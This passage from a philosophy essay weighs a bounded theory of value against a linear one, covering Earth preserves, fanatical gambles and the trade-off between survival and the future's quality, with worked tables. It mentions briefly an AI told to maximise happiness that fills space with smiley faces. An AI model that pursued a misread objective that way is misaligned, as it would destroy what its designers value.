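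Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, make the most detailed case for a preserve. They imagine a genie that will grant people one wish and can do anything physically possible with the reachable universe, but can't do moral reasoning. Humans are a product of evolution and probably aren't the best possible arrangement of matter by most moral standards, so a wish to maximise value might lead the genie to replace them. Baum and Owe propose keeping Earth and its surroundings for the life that already exists and optimising everything else. They leave the boundary open but suggest the preserve could include the whole solar system or even the Milky Way. They concede that this isn't the best option if value should simply be maximised, and call the case for it strong but not definitive.

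Haggstrom objects that the loss is small only as a fraction. Whoever chooses the preserve affects only what happens inside the Milky Way, so the other galaxies are irrelevant to how good the choice is. The choice might mean 10^24 thriving beings there instead of 10^45 even happier ones. To excuse this by pointing to the hedonium elsewhere may be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. (Haggstrom nevertheless shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.)

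On a linear theory the objection is correct, since each region adds its value independently. On the mixture it is correct about the Milky Way but not about a small preserve. If human civilisation is worthless on the linear theory and hedonium is worthless on the bounded one, expanding a preserve of s solar systems gains 0.99 · e^(−s) per solar system at the margin and loses 0.01. The gain and loss are equal at the marginal crossover, 4.6 solar systems. Preserving our own solar system is clearly worthwhile, since it gains 0.63 and loses 0.01. Expanding the preserve from five solar systems to the whole Milky Way gains less than 0.01 and loses about five billion.

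Someone who follows the mixture therefore needs another reason to support a preserve as large as Bostrom's. Baum and Owe suggest that people who disagree about what to do with the universe might go to war over it, and that a division everyone can live with could prevent that. Giving up the Milky Way would be worthwhile even on the linear theory if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than 1 in 20 billion.

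They also describe the preserve as a hedge in case the optimisation goes wrong. For instance, an AI told to maximise happiness might fill space with smiley faces. Suppose that both theories value the same thing, that the optimisation has a 10% chance of producing nothing of value, and that a solar system in the preserve is half as good as a successfully optimised one. Under the mixture, the best preserve then has about five solar systems, which is roughly the size that the disagreement about value justifies.

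### When a division fails

Dividing the universe between two theories works only if what happens in each theory's share matters little under the other theory. Baum and Owe discuss a view on which natural processes have value even on lifeless planets, so that people should leave nearly the whole universe as it is. On such a view, leaving a preserve around the Sun would not make up for transforming everything else. Baum and Owe doubt the view, partly because it seems almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be an improvement.

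The mixture's implications depend on whether the preservation view limits how bad transforming space can be. If the loss can never exceed one unit, the mixture favours transforming nearly everything, because the linear theory contributes 10^20 units. This overrides the preservation view rather than compromising with it. If each transformed solar system is as bad on the preservation view as it is good on the linear theory, the mixture favours whichever view has the higher credence. Someone with 1% credence in the linear theory and 2% in the preservation view should then leave nearly everything alone.

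Suffering creates a similar problem. If good and bad count separately and badness has no limit, a few hellish solar systems anywhere can cancel all the good in a human preserve. Forethought worries in particular about threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives up some resources. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the future may be bad by Bob's standards, even though he still controls plenty of space. Forethought concludes that trying hard to prevent such threats is worthwhile, even if this requires some sacrifice.

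The reverse problem, suffering inside the human preserve, is much less serious. Even if a preserve of one solar system were as bad on the linear theory as the best use of that space would be good, it would reduce the total value achievable on that theory by only two parts in 10^22. A small preserve therefore makes little difference on the linear theory even if it is very unpleasant, whereas on the bounded theory the rest of the universe is too big to ignore if it contains anything bad.

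A division also has to last, and *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers this harder than describing a good one, since humans could end up vastly outnumbered by capable machines. One suggestion is to create a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, though the paper asks whether engineering their preferences this way would be permissible. If the whole Milky Way were set aside as a preserve, someone who followed the mixture would have a reason to take back all but a few solar systems once the danger of war had passed. So the agreement would need some means of enforcement, or people who keep their promises even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome.

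### Gambles

Some choices can't be divided, such as the choice between a sure common-sense utopia and a gamble that yields either the best feasible future or extinction. On the mixture, common-sense utopia is worth 0.636 and the best future 10^20, so the gamble is better if the chance of winning exceeds about 6 × 10^−21, roughly the chance of correctly calling 67 coin tosses in a row. The only effect of 99% credence in the bounded theory is to make this threshold about 64 times as high as it is on the linear theory alone.

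| Credence in the linear theory | Size on which the theories agree | Chance of the best future needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | (No second theory) | 10^−22 |
| 1% | Small amounts (k = 1) | 6 × 10^−21 |
| One in a million | Small amounts (k = 1) | 6 × 10^−17 |
| 1% | One galaxy of 10^11 stars | 6 × 10^−10 |
| 1% | Everything reachable | 63% |
| 0 | (No second theory) | 63% |

The exchange rate matters far more here than the credence. Almost any gamble would still meet the resulting threshold if the linear theory were ten thousand times less likely, whereas setting the exchange rate so that the theories agree about everything reachable removes almost all of the linear theory's influence.

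These thresholds apply only if common-sense utopia is certain to stay small. A happy, peaceful civilisation in one solar system might later decide to settle others. If it had even a one-in-a-million chance of eventually achieving the best feasible future, it would be worth about 10^14 on the mixture, and a gamble on that future would need a better than one-in-a-million chance of success to be worth more. So the mixture usually favours keeping a good civilisation going and its options open. It favours the reckless gamble only when the alternative is permanent confinement or something very close to it.

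A theory of value can rank a fanatical gamble as better while a separate prohibition forbids taking it. Forethought makes this point in a note in *better futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, but adds that there is still something intuitively wrong with ranking such gambles higher. The prohibition doesn't address that intuition, because it restricts what people may do without changing the ranking.

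To have any effect at the largest scales, a prohibition on such gambles also has to apply regardless of the expected-value calculation, or carry a penalty that grows with the prize. Suppose a person is 99% sure that such gambles are wrong, but counts this in the calculation as a fixed penalty of a million units. A gamble with a 1 in 10^10 chance of the best future is worth 10^10 units on the mixture, which easily outweighs the penalty.

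### Survival against quality

Many real decisions involve a much less extreme trade-off between making survival more likely and making the future better if people survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example called Strong World Government. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from these weapons this century from 1% to zero. But it would reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

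The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, its total effect is

(P′ − P) · K + P′ · (K′ − K)

Here the gain from better odds of survival is 0.01 × 1 and the loss from a worse future is 1 × 0.05, so the government causes a net loss of 4% of the value at stake. It is still the better choice under Bostrom's rule of thumb for impartial altruists, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

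If the future is 5% less valuable on every theory, as in the original example, the theories agree that the government is a mistake. They disagree if the 5% is a loss of scale, for example if civilisation would otherwise put all 10^22 solar systems to their best use but uses only 95% of them under the government. A 5% drop in how well it uses each solar system would have the same effect, as long as quantity can make up for quality on the bounded theory.

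| | No world government | World government | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded theory | 0.99 | 1 | World government |
| Linear theory | 9.9 × 10^21 | 9.5 × 10^21 | No world government |
| Mixture | 9.9 × 10^19 | 9.5 × 10^19 | No world government |

Under the bounded theory, the reduction in scale loses practically no value, since 95% of the universe gets just as close to the ceiling as all of it. It would be worth permanently giving up all but 4.6 solar systems to remove a 1% risk of extinction. Under the mixture, removing that risk is worth giving up only 1% of the universe, as under the linear theory. The government would be better under the mixture only if fewer than about 25 solar systems were within reach, or if the theories agreed about a future that used more than 4% of everything reachable.

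Survival still matters on the linear theory. If the government removed a 20% risk to survival at the same cost, the outcome would be better on both theories, and the linear term would account for nearly all of the improvement. The linear term determines how much quality or scale to give up for a given increase in safety.

The linear term also affects which problems deserve attention when no single policy trades survival against the quality of the future. Suppose that survival is 99% likely and that the future, if we survive, would on average achieve 10% of its potential, the top of MacAskill's 5–10% range. On the linear theory, raising the chance of survival to 100% adds 0.1% of the best feasible value, while raising the average from 10% to 11% adds almost 1%, about ten times as much. On the bounded theory, raising the average is worth nothing if every surviving civilisation already has hundreds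 of well-used solar systems. The linear term therefore favours raising the average if the two improvements are equally hard to achieve, though they may not be.

The same is true of choices about who controls space. Moving a thousandth of all resources from a worthless use to the best one adds 10^19 solar systems' worth of value, which in this example is as good on the linear theory as removing the last 1% risk of extinction. It makes no difference on the bounded theory unless the resources would otherwise have produced something bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* mentions several ways to influence such outcomes, including a temporary ban on settling space and laws on digital rights that expire unless governments renew them. A reform that moved a thousandth of all resources would be worth 10^11 on the mixture even if it had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting. But the reform has to be more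 likely to help than to do equal harm, and that may be hard to know in advance.

The next table applies these results to the main kinds of choice, with p = 1%, k = 1 and R = 10^22. It assumes that no outcome is worse than extinction. (If disvalue has no limit, even the value of survival is in question.)

| Choice | Better on the bounded theory | Better on the linear theory | Term that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
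| Two small projects on one planet, with no wider effects | The more beneficial one | The same one | Neither, since they agree |
| Half a solar system for certain, or an even chance of 1.1 or extinction | The certain half | The gamble | Bounded |
| Whether to set aside one solar system that is worthless on the linear theory | Set it aside | Don't | Bounded |
| Whether to enlarge that preserve from five solar systems to the Milky Way | Enlarge it, very slightly | Don't | Linear |
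| Common-sense utopia for certain, or a one-in-a-million chance of the best future | Common-sense utopia | The gamble | Linear |
| Whether people on Earth should give up some wellbeing to settle other galaxies | Depends on the sacrifice | Settle them | Linear |
| Whether to remove a 1% risk of extinction at no cost | Remove it | Remove it | Neither, though the linear term supplies most of the value |
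| Whether to remove a 1% risk of extinction for 5% of the future's scale | Remove it | Don't | Linear |
| Better use of space by a civilisation that already fills it, or slightly safer survival | Safer survival | Depends on the size of each improvement | Linear |
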